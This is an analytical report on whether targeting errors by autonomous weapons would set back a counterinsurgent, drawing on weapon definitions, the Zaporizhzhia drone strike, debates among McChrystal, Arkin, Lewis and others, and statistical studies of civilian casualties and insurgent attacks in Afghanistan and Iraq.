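# What Mistaken Strikes by Autonomous Weapons Would Cost a Counterinsurgent

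## Autonomous strikes, targeting errors and wars among civilians

Counterinsurgency is war against an armed group whose members live among civilians. The counterinsurgent is the force fighting that group, whether the country's own government or a foreign army. Suppose it uses weapons that pick their own targets, and some of them kill the wrong people. Apart from the wrong done to the dead, there is the military question of whether these mistakes set back the counterinsurgent, and by how much.

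As of December 2026, no study has measured how a population responded to autonomous strikes in a counterinsurgency. Existing research is about human soldiers, pilots and gunners who bombed or killed civilians in Vietnam, Chechnya, Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and what the insurgents and survivors did next.

### Why a counterinsurgent needs civilians

A regular army usually has far more firepower than an insurgent group, but it lacks knowledge of who the insurgents are and where to find them. Civilians have some of that knowledge. Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, point out that insurgents cannot plant bombs, set ambushes or train without bystanders seeing something. A farmer who notices men digging beside the road at night can phone the army (researchers call this informing), keep quiet, or help the men dig.

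Condra and colleagues put this into a simple model. Insurgents turn fighters and organisational capital (money, weapons, leaders) into attacks. The counterinsurgent prevents some of these attacks, and prevents more of them when there are more troops per inhabitant and when civilians pass on a larger share of useful information.

As an invented example, suppose insurgents could mount 100 attacks a month, and the share prevented equals troop density times information sharing, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With density at 0.8 and sharing at 0.5, the army prevents 40 attacks and 60 go ahead. If angry civilians share half as much information, 80 go ahead. Against a thin force with density 0.2, the same drop in sharing raises attacks only from 90 to 95. New recruits, however, add more attacks against the thin force. Enough recruits to mount ten more attacks a month would add nine against the thin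 force and six against the dense one. The same deaths could therefore hurt one army mainly through lost tips and another mainly through new recruits. Condra and colleagues interpret the difference between Iraq and Afghanistan this way.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. States have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). This one is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which applies the term to a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the machine is, so a cheap drone can qualify when a very sophisticated missile does not. A weapon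 is still autonomous if someone is watching and can call off the attack, as long as the attack goes ahead when that person does nothing.

The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets. Software may still find and track the target, rank it against others, time the shot and guide the missile. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who tells a drone to destroy any tank of a given type in a valley has therefore left the choice of target to the machine.

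Remotely piloted drones differ from autonomous weapons, although newspapers call both "drones". An operator, who may sit thousands of miles away, controls the aircraft and decides on the strike. Much of the evidence on drones comes from the American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, which used remotely piloted aircraft.

In AI-assisted targeting, software detects or proposes targets and a person then approves them. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, reports that a senior technology official at US Central Command credited machine-learning algorithms known as Project Maven with helping to identify the targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) treats Israel's automated tools in Gaza separately from autonomous weapons.

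*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws the line differently. It argues that software which selects targets and directs force without an operator is itself an autonomous weapon, whatever munition carries out the order. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, prompted the paper. The harder case in practice is an officer who glances at each target the software nominates and approves them all. Formally that is AI-assisted targeting, but most of the errors would be the software's.

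Autonomous weapons have already killed people in Ukraine. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), the first deaths probably occurred about two years earlier, when a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants in a field near Bakhmut. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The drone had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna through which an operator could have reached it, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. An operator had apparently programmed it to fly to the station and select a final target there, such as a propane tank, from the objects it had been trained to recognise. This account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage.

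Neither case provides much evidence about counterinsurgency. Russia and Ukraine are fighting a war between states, and Russia is not trying to police Zaporizhzhia or get tips from its residents.

### Misidentified targets and collateral damage

Some civilians die in strikes because the attacker misidentified them as combatants, as when a sniper shoots a farmer in a ditch, thinking the farmer is a fighter. Civilian deaths are collateral damage only when the attacker identified a military target correctly and the civilians were near it, as when a pilot bombs a commander's house and kills the family next door.

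The farmer in the ditch is a real case. In another incident, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Lewis, in a 2018 report for the research organisation CNA, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. People made all of these decisions, so a fair comparison would judge autonomous weapons against a human record that includes many such errors.

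Two easily confused rates describe how often a system misidentifies people. The false-positive rate is the share of the civilians it assesses whom it wrongly classes as combatants. The mistaken-strike share is the share of all strikes that were aimed at someone wrongly identified as a combatant. When combatants are a small share of the people assessed (a low base rate), even a tiny false-positive rate can lead to a large mistaken-strike share.

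Most studies of civilian harm cannot distinguish misidentification from collateral damage. Condra and colleagues used records from the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, which list the party responsible, the weapon, and the numbers of men, women and children killed or wounded. The records do not show whether soldiers had mistaken the victim for a fighter. The totals also include traffic accidents, which accounted for over 16 per cent of the women and children ISAF harmed, while air strikes accounted for only about 6 per cent of casualties. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" likewise covers both force against people whom commanders never meant to target and unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

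A strike on the commander's house brings some military gain because it removes a commander, but a strike on the farmer brings none. An estimate that averages over both kinds of death includes that gain, so it may understate how much a purely mistaken strike harms the counterinsurgent.

The Zaporizhzhia deaths fit neither description well. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If the propane tanks were a legitimate military target, the deaths were collateral damage caused by a flying error. If they were not, whoever chose the petrol station was at fault. Either way, the best-documented civilian deaths from an autonomous weapon did not result from the error most people worry about, in which software mistakes a civilian for a combatant.

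### How harm to civilians could change the violence

Condra and colleagues set out four routes from a dead civilian to a change in insurgent attacks.

Someone whose brother was killed at a checkpoint may join the local insurgents or hide weapons for them. This revenge effect should be local, because it depends on having known the victim, and slow, because a new recruit takes time to become useful. The researchers therefore look for it over two to three months.

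Propaganda about a mistaken strike can recruit people who live far from it. For example, a student three provinces away who has lost nobody might join the insurgency after watching a video of a victim's funeral. If this is common, attacks should rise even in places where no civilian was hurt.

The information effect can increase attacks even if insurgents gain no recruits. A shopkeeper who used to report strangers stops calling after hearing that soldiers have killed a neighbour, and the soldiers don't find the next roadside bomb. Attacks should rise within days or weeks. Conversely, when insurgents kill civilians, people should inform more and attacks should fall.

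The capacity effect works in the opposite direction to the other three. Commanders accept more danger to civilians when the target is valuable, so civilian deaths tend to accompany successful strikes. If a strike kills a bomb-maker and two neighbours, attacks may drop for about a fortnight until the group finds a replacement.

Researchers use these differences in timing and distance to tell the routes apart, but they usually observe only the total number of attacks. If lost tips lead to five more attacks and the bomb-maker's death prevents five, the total stays the same. A study can therefore find no change in attacks even if the population has turned against the army.

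### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

Armies harm the most civilians where the fighting is heaviest, and insurgents also attack most there. A simple comparison of violent and quiet districts would therefore show a correlation between civilian casualties and attacks even if the casualties provoked no attacks. The studies use four main designs to avoid this problem.

**Comparison within a place over time** compares each district with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences between districts, such as terrain or a long history of rebellion. Condra and colleagues followed Afghan districts in two-week periods from January 2009 to March 2010, during which 4,077 civilian casualties were recorded. Because the number of civilians harmed in a given firefight is partly chance, they could treat a fortnight with unusually high casualties much like an experiment. This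 design cannot remove the effect of other things that change in the district at the same time. If the army launches an offensive in June, the offensive may increase both civilian casualties and attacks.

A placebo test, which checks whether next month's casualties "predict" this month's attacks, gives some protection against mistaking correlation for causation. Later casualties cannot have caused earlier attacks, so a positive result means that some hidden trend is driving both. Once Condra and colleagues had controlled for the recent trend in violence, the casualties ISAF caused passed this test, but those the insurgents caused failed it, so findings about the latter deserve less trust.

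**Matching** compares places that looked alike beforehand, such as two districts with the same recent trend in attacks, only one of which then suffered civilian casualties. The difference that later appears between them is the estimated effect of the casualties. The estimate is persuasive to the extent that the pairs really are alike, and researchers can match only on what someone recorded. If one district had a more aggressive army unit and nobody recorded that, the estimate will include the effect of the unit's behaviour.

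The **instrumental variables** method requires an outside event that affects insurgent attacks only by changing the number of strikes. Strong wind is a plausible candidate if it keeps drones on the ground. If insurgents attack less in the weeks after windy days, the likely reason is that there were fewer strikes. But wind might also reduce attacks directly by keeping insurgents indoors, and data alone can seldom rule that out. The estimate also covers only the strikes that wind would have stopped, and strikes urgent enough to carry out in any weather may have quite different consequences.

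**Regression discontinuity** compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose an air force bombs villages that score below 50 on a security index and spares the rest. Villages scoring 49 and 51 are nearly identical, but only those at 49 are bombed, so a later difference between them is good evidence of what the bombing did. It is weak evidence about villages far from the cut-off, such as those scoring 10 or 90. The comparison fails if officials manipulated the scores, or if something else, such as aid money, changed at the same cut-off.

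What the researcher counts as an attack matters in any of these designs. The Afghan figures come from soldiers' reports, which include firefights whether the insurgents or the army started them. Condra and colleagues therefore put most weight on roadside bombs, since insurgents plant nearly all of them. Counting only casualties can also miss harm. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, a summary by researchers who studied US drone strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012, reports that strikes displaced on average five per cent of the nearby population, even when they killed no civilians.

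A researcher could apply any of the four designs to autonomous strikes if a counterinsurgency had enough such strikes and records of which ones a person had approved. Even recent work on civilian harm, such as *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025), draws on Afghanistan, where people made the decisions. Some of what it studies should carry over, because a bereaved family has lost as much, and a mistaken strike removes no insurgent, whether a person or a machine chose the target. Using its numbers also requires assuming that survivors blame the army about as much for a machine's choice as for a soldier's, and that they know or care which it was.

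## Four positions on whether errors give militaries a reason for restraint

Armies sometimes hold back a weapon because using it would be wrong or illegal. They might also hold it back for a selfish reason, if its mistakes help the enemy. With autonomous weapons, restraint could mean not fielding them, keeping them away from where civilians live, or having a person approve each attack. Soldiers and scholars have taken roughly four positions on whether the selfish reason exists and whether anyone acts on it. Much of the argument is about human soldiers and needs an extra premise or two to apply to machines.

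### Mistakes defeat the purpose

General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan in June 2009, told his troops that every innocent person they killed created ten new enemies, a calculation he called "insurgent math" (Hastings, 2010, *The Runaway General*). Command Sergeant Major Michael Hall, one of his aides, put the number at twenty (Type Investigations, 2013).

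Hall pointed to the growth of the insurgency, from at most 2,000 fighters before US forces stepped up their violence to at least 30,000 four years later. At twenty recruits per death, about 1,400 civilian deaths would explain the whole increase. But some of those fighters may have joined for pay, out of conviction or under threat, and the totals don't show how many joined for each reason. The figures of ten and twenty recruits per death are rules of thumb for persuading soldiers, not measurements.

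McChrystal did a different calculation in a London speech that October, which *McChrystal Pushes COIN, COIN, COIN* (2009) quotes at length (COIN is military shorthand for counterinsurgency). If soldiers kill two of the ten insurgents in an area, subtraction leaves eight. There may be only two left if six of the survivors decide the work has become too dangerous. McChrystal thought twenty was more likely, because each dead man had a father, a brother, a son and friends.

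The people killed in this sum are insurgents, so it applies to accurate strikes too. An autonomous weapon that never hit the wrong person would still anger the brothers of the insurgents it killed. The sum also allows for deterrence, represented by the six insurgents who quit. People who favour more force are counting on that outcome.

Civilians can hurt an army by staying silent as well as by joining the insurgents. Baker (2009) reported in *U.S. Needs to Redefine Afghan Fight, Top Commander Says* that McChrystal called villagers "supremely rational and practical people" who support whoever can protect them and provide what they need. An army that promises protection and then kills a villager's relative gives the village a reason to seek protection from someone else.

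Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, raises a similar worry about AI-assisted targeting. In British doctrine, a legal adviser says whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether they should. Summers argues that even a lawful strike can lead a community to stop cooperating with the army and giving it intelligence. If so, a weapon that obeyed the law of war perfectly could still harm the army that used it.

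None of this counts against autonomy in particular unless machines make many mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that they will in close ground combat. He begins with his own error. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

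Ramos concludes that a machine should inform such decisions but not make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But on a street, a crouching child could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier decides which by reading intent and context, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. "AI computes; it does not judge", Ramos writes, and he doesn't expect more data or computing power to change that.

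The story supports this less well than the argument does. A human made the mistake, with good information and excellent troops, and the victims were American soldiers, so the story can't show how Afghan villagers would have reacted. The claim about judgement is also a claim about what machines will never do, and testing them in streets would settle it better than explaining how they work.

Applied to autonomous weapons, the position needs five premises:

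- (1a) In wars among civilians, autonomous weapons will often take the wrong person for a fighter.
- (1b) These deaths bring the insurgents recruits and helpers.
- (1c) They also make other civilians stop informing.
- (1d) People react to a machine's mistake at least as strongly as to a soldier's.
- (1e) The attacks that result outnumber those that the weapon's accurate strikes prevent.

Someone who accepts everything except 1e should see mistakes as worth reducing, but not as a reason to give up the weapon.

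### Machines can err less than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, starts from how badly people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. The survey also found that 17 per cent of soldiers and marines agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents.

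Arkin gives six reasons to think that robots could do better than soldiers. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. Engineers can give it sensors that see more than human eyes, and build it without fear or anger. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. And a robot working beside soldiers could report their abuses, which might make them behave better.

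Ramos's firefight may have been a case of scenario fulfilment, since he expected an approaching enemy and heard every report as confirmation. Ramos says that a system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. So he and Arkin largely agree about how people make mistakes, but disagree about who should make the final decision.

The survey supports this argument less than it seems to. A marine who kicks a shopkeeper usually hasn't mistaken the shopkeeper for an insurgent. Removing anger would prevent the kick but would not help a weapon tell a sickle from a rifle. Arkin's point about self-preservation is more relevant to misidentification, because soldiers who fear an attack may shoot before they are sure of their target.

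Arkin, whom others cite in support of autonomy, is also cautious about its use in counterinsurgency. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he said that ethical autonomous robots were not a short-term goal for such wars. He expected them to succeed first in wars between states and in narrow, well-defined situations, and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards. He included telling targets from non-targets among the "profound technological challenges". Sensors have improved a great deal since then, but a sharper image of a man with a shovel still does not show whether he is burying a pipe or a bomb.

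Larry Lewis of CNA also stresses human error but draws a different lesson from it. He thinks a person at the trigger is a poor safeguard, because by then the person is frightened, hurried or badly informed. He thinks decisions are better made earlier. Planners can study normal life in a village so that troops don't mistake a farmer's routine for an ambush, or place snipers in advance so that a unit in trouble has less need to call in an airstrike. NATO forces in Afghanistan began adopting such measures in 2009, and Lewis reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the mission or the troops' safety.

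Lewis wants human control across the whole targeting process, from planning and testing onwards, and AI that protects civilians, for instance by improving estimates of collateral damage. Lewis thinks militaries should first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water or in air defence. They should then compare how often weapons with and without autonomy hit the wrong people. If the autonomous ones did so less often, using them might count as a precaution under the law of war.

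Lewis thinks a good weapon isn't enough. In Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualties more often than manned aircraft did, despite excellent cameras, because the people involved shared information poorly. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) likewise urges the Pentagon to define human judgement throughout the engagement process, instead of fixating on what an operator can do once the weapon is active.

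Critics of Arkin doubt that better machines would reduce killing. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on autonomous weapons, points out that systematic violence has marked some of the most destructive episodes in modern history, including colonial wars and genocide, so removing anger from killing does not make it rare. Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, expects wars with more machines and fewer soldiers to be easier to start, harder to finish and just as messy for civilians.

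In counterinsurgency, this problem would show up as an increase in the number of strikes. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes a month and five hit the wrong person. Machines hit the wrong person in only two of every 100 strikes, but because they are cheap and quick, the army now carries out 400 a month. It then kills eight people by mistake each month instead of five, even though the machines are more accurate.

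For mistakes to favour autonomy, four things have to be true:

- (2a) Soldiers often kill the wrong people because of fear, fatigue, anger or expectation.
- (2b) In the same setting, a machine would misidentify fewer people.
- (2c) Armies would not cancel out the improvement by striking much more often.
- (2d) People do not resent a machine's mistake so much more that fewer mistakes still provoke more attacks.

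Nothing here denies that civilian deaths help insurgents. If they do, an army has a selfish reason to buy whichever weapon kills fewer civilians.

### Force works, or its costs are bearable

In spring 2010 McChrystal visited a small outpost near Kandahar whose platoon of 25 had just lost its third man in a year, Corporal Michael Ingram. The platoon's commanders had repeatedly asked to demolish the house where he died, which the Taliban often fought from. Their superiors refused because of new rules meant to avoid upsetting civilians. Hastings records one soldier telling McChrystal, "The more we pull back, the more we restrain ourselves, the stronger it's getting." McChrystal said that "fire costs you," though he agreed that soldiers had to use it there and that the area had probably made no progress.

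A comment at Small Wars Journal (2009), signed Gian Gentile, makes a strategic version of the soldiers' complaint, objecting that winning over the population had become so dominant an idea that it shut out other strategies, such as wearing the enemy down. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010, moved some way towards this view. He wrote in a directive published by CENTCOM, the US command for the region, that protecting Afghans "does require killing, capturing, or turning the insurgents". The directive also told commanders to establish before a strike that no civilians were present, with two exceptions concerning risk to their own and Afghan forces.

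US aircraft dropped 2,100 bombs and missiles on Taliban targets from June to September 2010, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Small Wars Journal. Between early July and early October, special forces killed 300 mid-level commanders and 800 foot soldiers and captured another 2,000. Those are large losses for an insurgency of perhaps 30,000, but they don't show whether attacks fell, which depends on how quickly the Taliban replaced its commanders and how good the replacements were.

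In 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, asked whether the United States was killing, capturing or deterring terrorists faster than others could recruit them. Thrall and Goepner (2018), in *Counterinsurgency Math Revisited*, estimate that the number of Islamist-inspired terrorists rose from 32,200 when the war on terror began to 109,000 when they wrote, although the United States had killed 60,000 since 2015. Recruitment outpaced killing, but the totals cannot show whether the killing caused the recruitment, or how many terrorists there would have been if the United States had killed fewer.

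The soldiers near Kandahar cared most about their own survival. Felter and Shapiro (2017) use a British soldier's memoir of fighting in France to illustrate the conflict between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians. When troops entered a building where a French family might be hiding, announcing themselves could save the family but give any Germans inside the chance to shoot first. The Pulitzer Center reported that McChrystal accepted more risk to his own forces to win over Afghans. June 2010, with 102 deaths, was the deadliest month of the war until then. One month is weak evidence that restraint endangers soldiers, especially during a troop surge, and Lewis found that restraint did not appear to increase soldiers' deaths.

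Sending a machine into the building instead of soldiers seems to remove this dilemma, whether the machine is autonomous or remotely piloted. Autonomy lets machines act faster, in greater numbers and without a radio link that the enemy can jam. Saving soldiers' lives is therefore mostly an argument for unmanned weapons in general, and it supports autonomy only where remote control is too slow, needs too many operators or fails.

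A defender of autonomous strikes on these grounds needs the following:

- (3a) Strikes remove fighters, leaders and weapons faster than insurgents can replace them.
- (3b) Strikes frighten more people out of helping the insurgents than they anger into it.
- (3c) Autonomous weapons save soldiers whom the alternatives would put at risk.
- (3d) These gains are worth more than whatever the mistaken strikes cost.

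The last premise allows for two different views. Some people think that strikes reduce violence overall, even counting the mistakes. Others admit that strikes increase it overall but accept this in order to kill a particular leader or keep a platoon alive.

### The cost falls on someone else

Even if mistakes lose wars, the people who decide to use autonomous weapons may have little reason to care. This position is an inference from how armies divide their work, and few writers defend it as a doctrine. If a squadron based far away sends a drone that kills a farmer, and the farmer's sons bury a bomb in the road, the bomb will probably kill infantry or local police. The officials who bought the drone may have changed jobs by then.

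Type Investigations reported that researchers who studied Afghanistan found the reaction to civilian casualties to be mostly local and to fade after about fourteen weeks. That is short enough for a unit on a year-long tour to suffer for its own mistakes. An infantry commander living in the district could therefore face the reaction, while distance would protect a squadron based elsewhere. If armies launched autonomous weapons mainly from elsewhere, the units responsible for mistakes would be further separated from the consequences.

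In wars between states, a military may lose few tips from civilians when it strikes them by mistake. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes the deaths in Zaporizhzhia as the first reported case of autonomous weapons being used against civilians, and thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime. Russia was not relying on the city's residents for tips, but the deaths may have harmed it in other ways. Summers notes that a lawful strike can split a coalition or anger a third country whose support a peace settlement needs.

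The same reasoning would make the counterinsurgency evidence irrelevant to armies that use autonomous weapons only against tanks and ships. The Daily Signal's *We Shouldn't Be So Worried About Killer Robots* (2015) claimed that American designs were for deserts, rural areas and open seas, far from large numbers of civilians. That assumption is less safe now. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the Pentagon as moving aggressively to field military AI, and in a wider range of settings than earlier autonomous systems. The enemy can also change during a war. The US forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 to fight a regular army were soon using much of the same equipment against insurgents.

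McChrystal is a counterexample. He ran the war, saw civilian deaths as a threat to it, and berated the commanders responsible. But other officers had distorted his rules by the time they reached the outpost near Kandahar. Soldiers there carried a card with instructions to patrol only where they were reasonably certain they would not need lethal force to defend themselves. A limit in a weapon's software would be harder for officers down the chain of command to distort, but someone who felt the consequences of mistaken strikes would still have to put it there.

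The position comes down to four claims:

- (4a) Much of the cost arrives after the people who chose the weapon have moved on.
- (4b) It falls mainly on local allies and other units.
- (4c) In wars between states, losing the goodwill of enemy civilians costs little.
- (4d) No superior, court or electorate makes the deciders pay for it.

Only 4c concerns how much mistaken strikes hurt a counterinsurgent. The others concern who bears the consequences, so someone can accept them and also believe that mistakes lose wars.

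### Where the positions disagree

The most basic dispute is whether harming civilians increases insurgent violence. McChrystal expected bereaved relatives to fight (1b), while advocates of force expect frightened people to stay out of the fighting (3b). Both reactions surely occur, even within one family, so the disagreement is about which is more common.

Whether civilians stop informing (1c) is a separate question. If they do, the loss of tips might also hurt an army with autonomous weapons, because it would know less about where to send the weapons.

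It is also unclear whether people react to the wrongful death or to the strike itself. If homes shaking at night and the deaths of local fighters provoke most of the response, a perfectly accurate machine would provoke most of it too. Arkin's better robots would then save lives but do little to win the war. If people react mainly to wrongful deaths, accuracy has great military value, and the dispute is then about how often machines err compared with soldiers in the same streets (1a and 2b). Ramos and Arkin make opposite forecasts about this, and both could be right in different settings.

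People might also judge a machine's mistake differently from a human's (1d and 2d). A family could find it more insulting that nobody decided to kill their son, could see his death as an accident, or might not care about the difference. McChrystal said that Afghans sometimes blamed foreign troops for Taliban bombs, reasoning that the bombs wouldn't have been there without the troops. People who reason that way would probably blame the army whether a person or a machine had chosen the target.

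Finally, errors that harm an army restrain it only if its commanders notice the harm and can act on it (4d). The soldiers near Kandahar knew what a buried bomb can do, but they did not agree with their general that holding fire would lead to fewer bombs.

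## Whether civilian casualties lead to more insurgent attacks: Afghanistan and Iraq

McChrystal and the soldiers near Kandahar argued from what they had seen, but two linked studies counted attacks across whole countries. In Afghanistan, attacks rose for months in districts where international forces had harmed civilians, while in Iraq they rose for a week or two. Both effects are smaller and less certain than the researchers' summaries suggest.

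### The Afghan records

Condra and colleagues used 2,118 incidents from the records of ISAF's Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell. When an ISAF unit harmed a civilian, it had four hours to radio a first report and 24 hours to send a second. If the civilian died, the unit also had to send a third report to the legal adviser at headquarters within 72 hours. The cell collected the reports, checked them against the press, and removed people whose status was doubtful, such as interpreters and security guards. Insurgents had caused more than 86 per cent of the casualties, mostly with roadside bombs.

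The records probably miss some misidentified victims because they start with a unit's own report. If soldiers shot a farmer and still believed he was a fighter, they would not have reported a civilian casualty. The category closest to misidentification is "escalation of force", in which soldiers fire on an unknown vehicle or person approaching a convoy or checkpoint. It accounted for about 11 per cent of the women and children ISAF harmed.

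The researchers compared the casualties with 24,937 reports of fighting, sorted by district and fortnight. For their main estimate, they matched district-fortnights that were in the same quarter of the year, had the same ethnic make-up (Pashtun, non-Pashtun or mixed), and had similar violence at the time and over the previous three months. Within each matched group, they tested whether more civilian casualties caused by ISAF in one fortnight were associated with more attacks over six weeks, then averaged the results across groups.

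The matched places had similar levels of violence before the casualties. Afterwards, attacks rose more where ISAF had harmed more civilians. The difference peaked at fourteen weeks, and violence stayed higher for about six months. The fourteen weeks that Type Investigations reported is therefore when the reaction peaked, not when it ended.

The matching worked badly for casualties that insurgents caused. Attacks were already more frequent in those places before the casualties occurred, so the later figures are weak evidence about the casualties' effect.

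### One extra attack or six

In the July 2010 version of their paper, Condra and colleagues wrote that a typical ISAF incident, with two casualties, led to six more attacks over six weeks in a district of average size. In the October revision, they changed six to one in the abstract, results and conclusion but left it in the introduction, apparently by oversight.

Both numbers come from the same estimate of about 0.03. In July the researchers took it to mean that each casualty led to 0.03 extra attacks per 1,000 inhabitants. The average district had 83,000 people, so two casualties would lead to 0.03 × 2 × 83, or about five attacks, close to the six they reported. But they had also divided casualties by population. Because both quantities are per 1,000 inhabitants, the population cancels out, and one casualty goes with 0.03 extra attacks in the whole district.

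This rules out six extra attacks but falls short of one. The estimate, 0.031 in the October table, is an average per fortnight, so two casualties imply 0.031 × 2 × 3, or about 0.2 extra attacks over six weeks, including the fortnight of the casualties. If the count starts a fortnight later, the estimate rises to 0.083, or about 0.5 attacks. If it starts two fortnights later, the estimate is 0.097, or about 0.6. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers link ten casualties to about one extra roadside bomb over two months, which also comes to 0.2 for two casualties.

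The estimate of six additional attacks is an error. The researchers corrected it to one, which is safe as an upper limit, though half an attack is closer to what their table supports.

A district of 83,000 people with average violence saw about seven violent incidents in six weeks, so six more attacks would have nearly doubled the fighting, while half an attack more would have raised it by about 7 per cent. Across the country, ISAF caused fewer than 600 of the recorded civilian casualties, equivalent to about 300 typical civilian casualty incidents. If each of these led to one extra attack, together they would account for little more than 1 per cent of the fighting in the data, and perhaps a few per cent once the later months are included.

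A small rise in attacks is compatible with a fair number of recruits, so that doesn't make McChrystal's figure of ten new enemies per death absurd. If there were 30,000 insurgents, as his aide Michael Hall believed, then each took part in an average of one recorded incident every eighteen months, counting one fighter per incident. At that rate, six or seven fighters would produce half an attack in six weeks, which is about three fighters for each person ISAF killed or wounded. This calculation is crude, because real attacks involve several people and new recruits may fight less often than old ones.

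### Telling revenge from the other routes

Condra and colleagues used timing to investigate which of the four routes (revenge, propaganda, information or capacity) produced the rise. Roadside bombs were more common in the fortnights after ISAF caused civilian casualties, but this link disappeared once they controlled for the district's average violence over the previous six weeks. The casualties did predict a higher average number of roadside bombs over the following six weeks (p = 0.03, so chance alone would produce a link this strong about three times in a hundred). They took this slow rise as a sign of recruitment.

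A quick response could still have been hidden if losing tips from civilians increased attacks while killing commanders reduced them by a similar amount. The researchers reasoned that strikes on valuable targets should mostly hurt men, so if civilians gave fewer tips, attacks should rise soon after ISAF harmed women and children. They found no quick change in attacks, whoever the victims were.

Civilian casualties in neighbouring districts had little effect on a district's attacks, which fits anger among people who knew the victims better than it fits propaganda, which could spread more widely. Nearly all the response came from Pashtun areas, where, the researchers note, custom places a high value on personal revenge. This explanation may be right, but non-Pashtun districts had less than a fifth as many attacks per head and about a tenth as many civilians killed by ISAF, so there was little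 data from which to measure a response there.

The test for propaganda would also miss a nationwide effect. Condra and colleagues controlled for the month so that a national fighting season would not distort their results. If a video of a mistaken strike raised recruitment across the whole country at once, this control would remove that effect too. They can show that anger did not spread much from one district to the next, but they cannot rule out that it led people several provinces away to take up arms.

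The finding also depends on which attacks one counts. Over the longer run, the regression (a method that relates attacks to casualties while holding other measured factors constant) found a clear effect on roadside bombs but none on all attacks combined (p = 0.84). The researchers trust the roadside bomb data more, but those data fail a version of the placebo test. Later civilian casualties caused by ISAF did not "predict" earlier attacks of all kinds combined, but they did "predict" earlier roadside bombs (p = 0.01), even with a control for the recent trend. Some other factor may therefore have increased both casualties and roadside bombs.

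### Both sides pay in Iraq

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), studied Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. They had no military casualty records and relied on Iraq Body Count, a non-profit organisation that counts civilian deaths using press, hospital and morgue reports. They separated deaths caused by the US-led Coalition from those insurgents caused while attacking Coalition or government targets. They put sectarian murders and killings by unidentified perpetrators in other categories.

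Their equation relates the change in attacks from one week to the next to the change in killings a week earlier:

*a*(t) − *a*(t−1) = β[*c*(t−1) − *c*(t−2)] + γ[*n*(t−1) − *n*(t−2)] + controls

*a* is insurgent attacks per 100,000 people, *c* is the number of civilians the Coalition killed, and *n* is the number of civilians insurgents killed. Using changes removes the effect of permanent differences between districts. The controls account for population density, unemployment, and political shifts from one half-year to the next in Sunni, Shia, Kurdish and mixed areas.

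If killings make civilians withdraw help from whoever did the killing, β should be positive and γ negative. The estimates were 0.0027 for β and −0.0168 for γ. Insurgents attacked more in the week after the Coalition killed civilians, and less in the week after they killed civilians themselves. The second result makes sense if a shopkeeper whose neighbour died in a car bombing is readier to tell soldiers who built the bomb, but it is hard to explain by anger at foreigners alone.

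In a draft of *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2010) found no change in the average rate of attacks over the four weeks after civilian casualties. When they matched districts with similar recent violence, they found that attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians, but only for about two weeks.

The effects were also concentrated in the more urban half of districts. In the others, the response to Coalition killings was absent or reversed. Cities have more witnesses, and insurgents find it harder to work out which of them informed. The effects were clearest in districts with no dominant sect, where rival militias had trouble policing everyone and more people were open to changing sides. (The article's abstract reports no reaction against the Coalition in mixed areas, but its introduction and results report one.) In Sunni districts, the estimated response to Coalition killings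 was larger but too imprecise to distinguish from zero in the main analysis.

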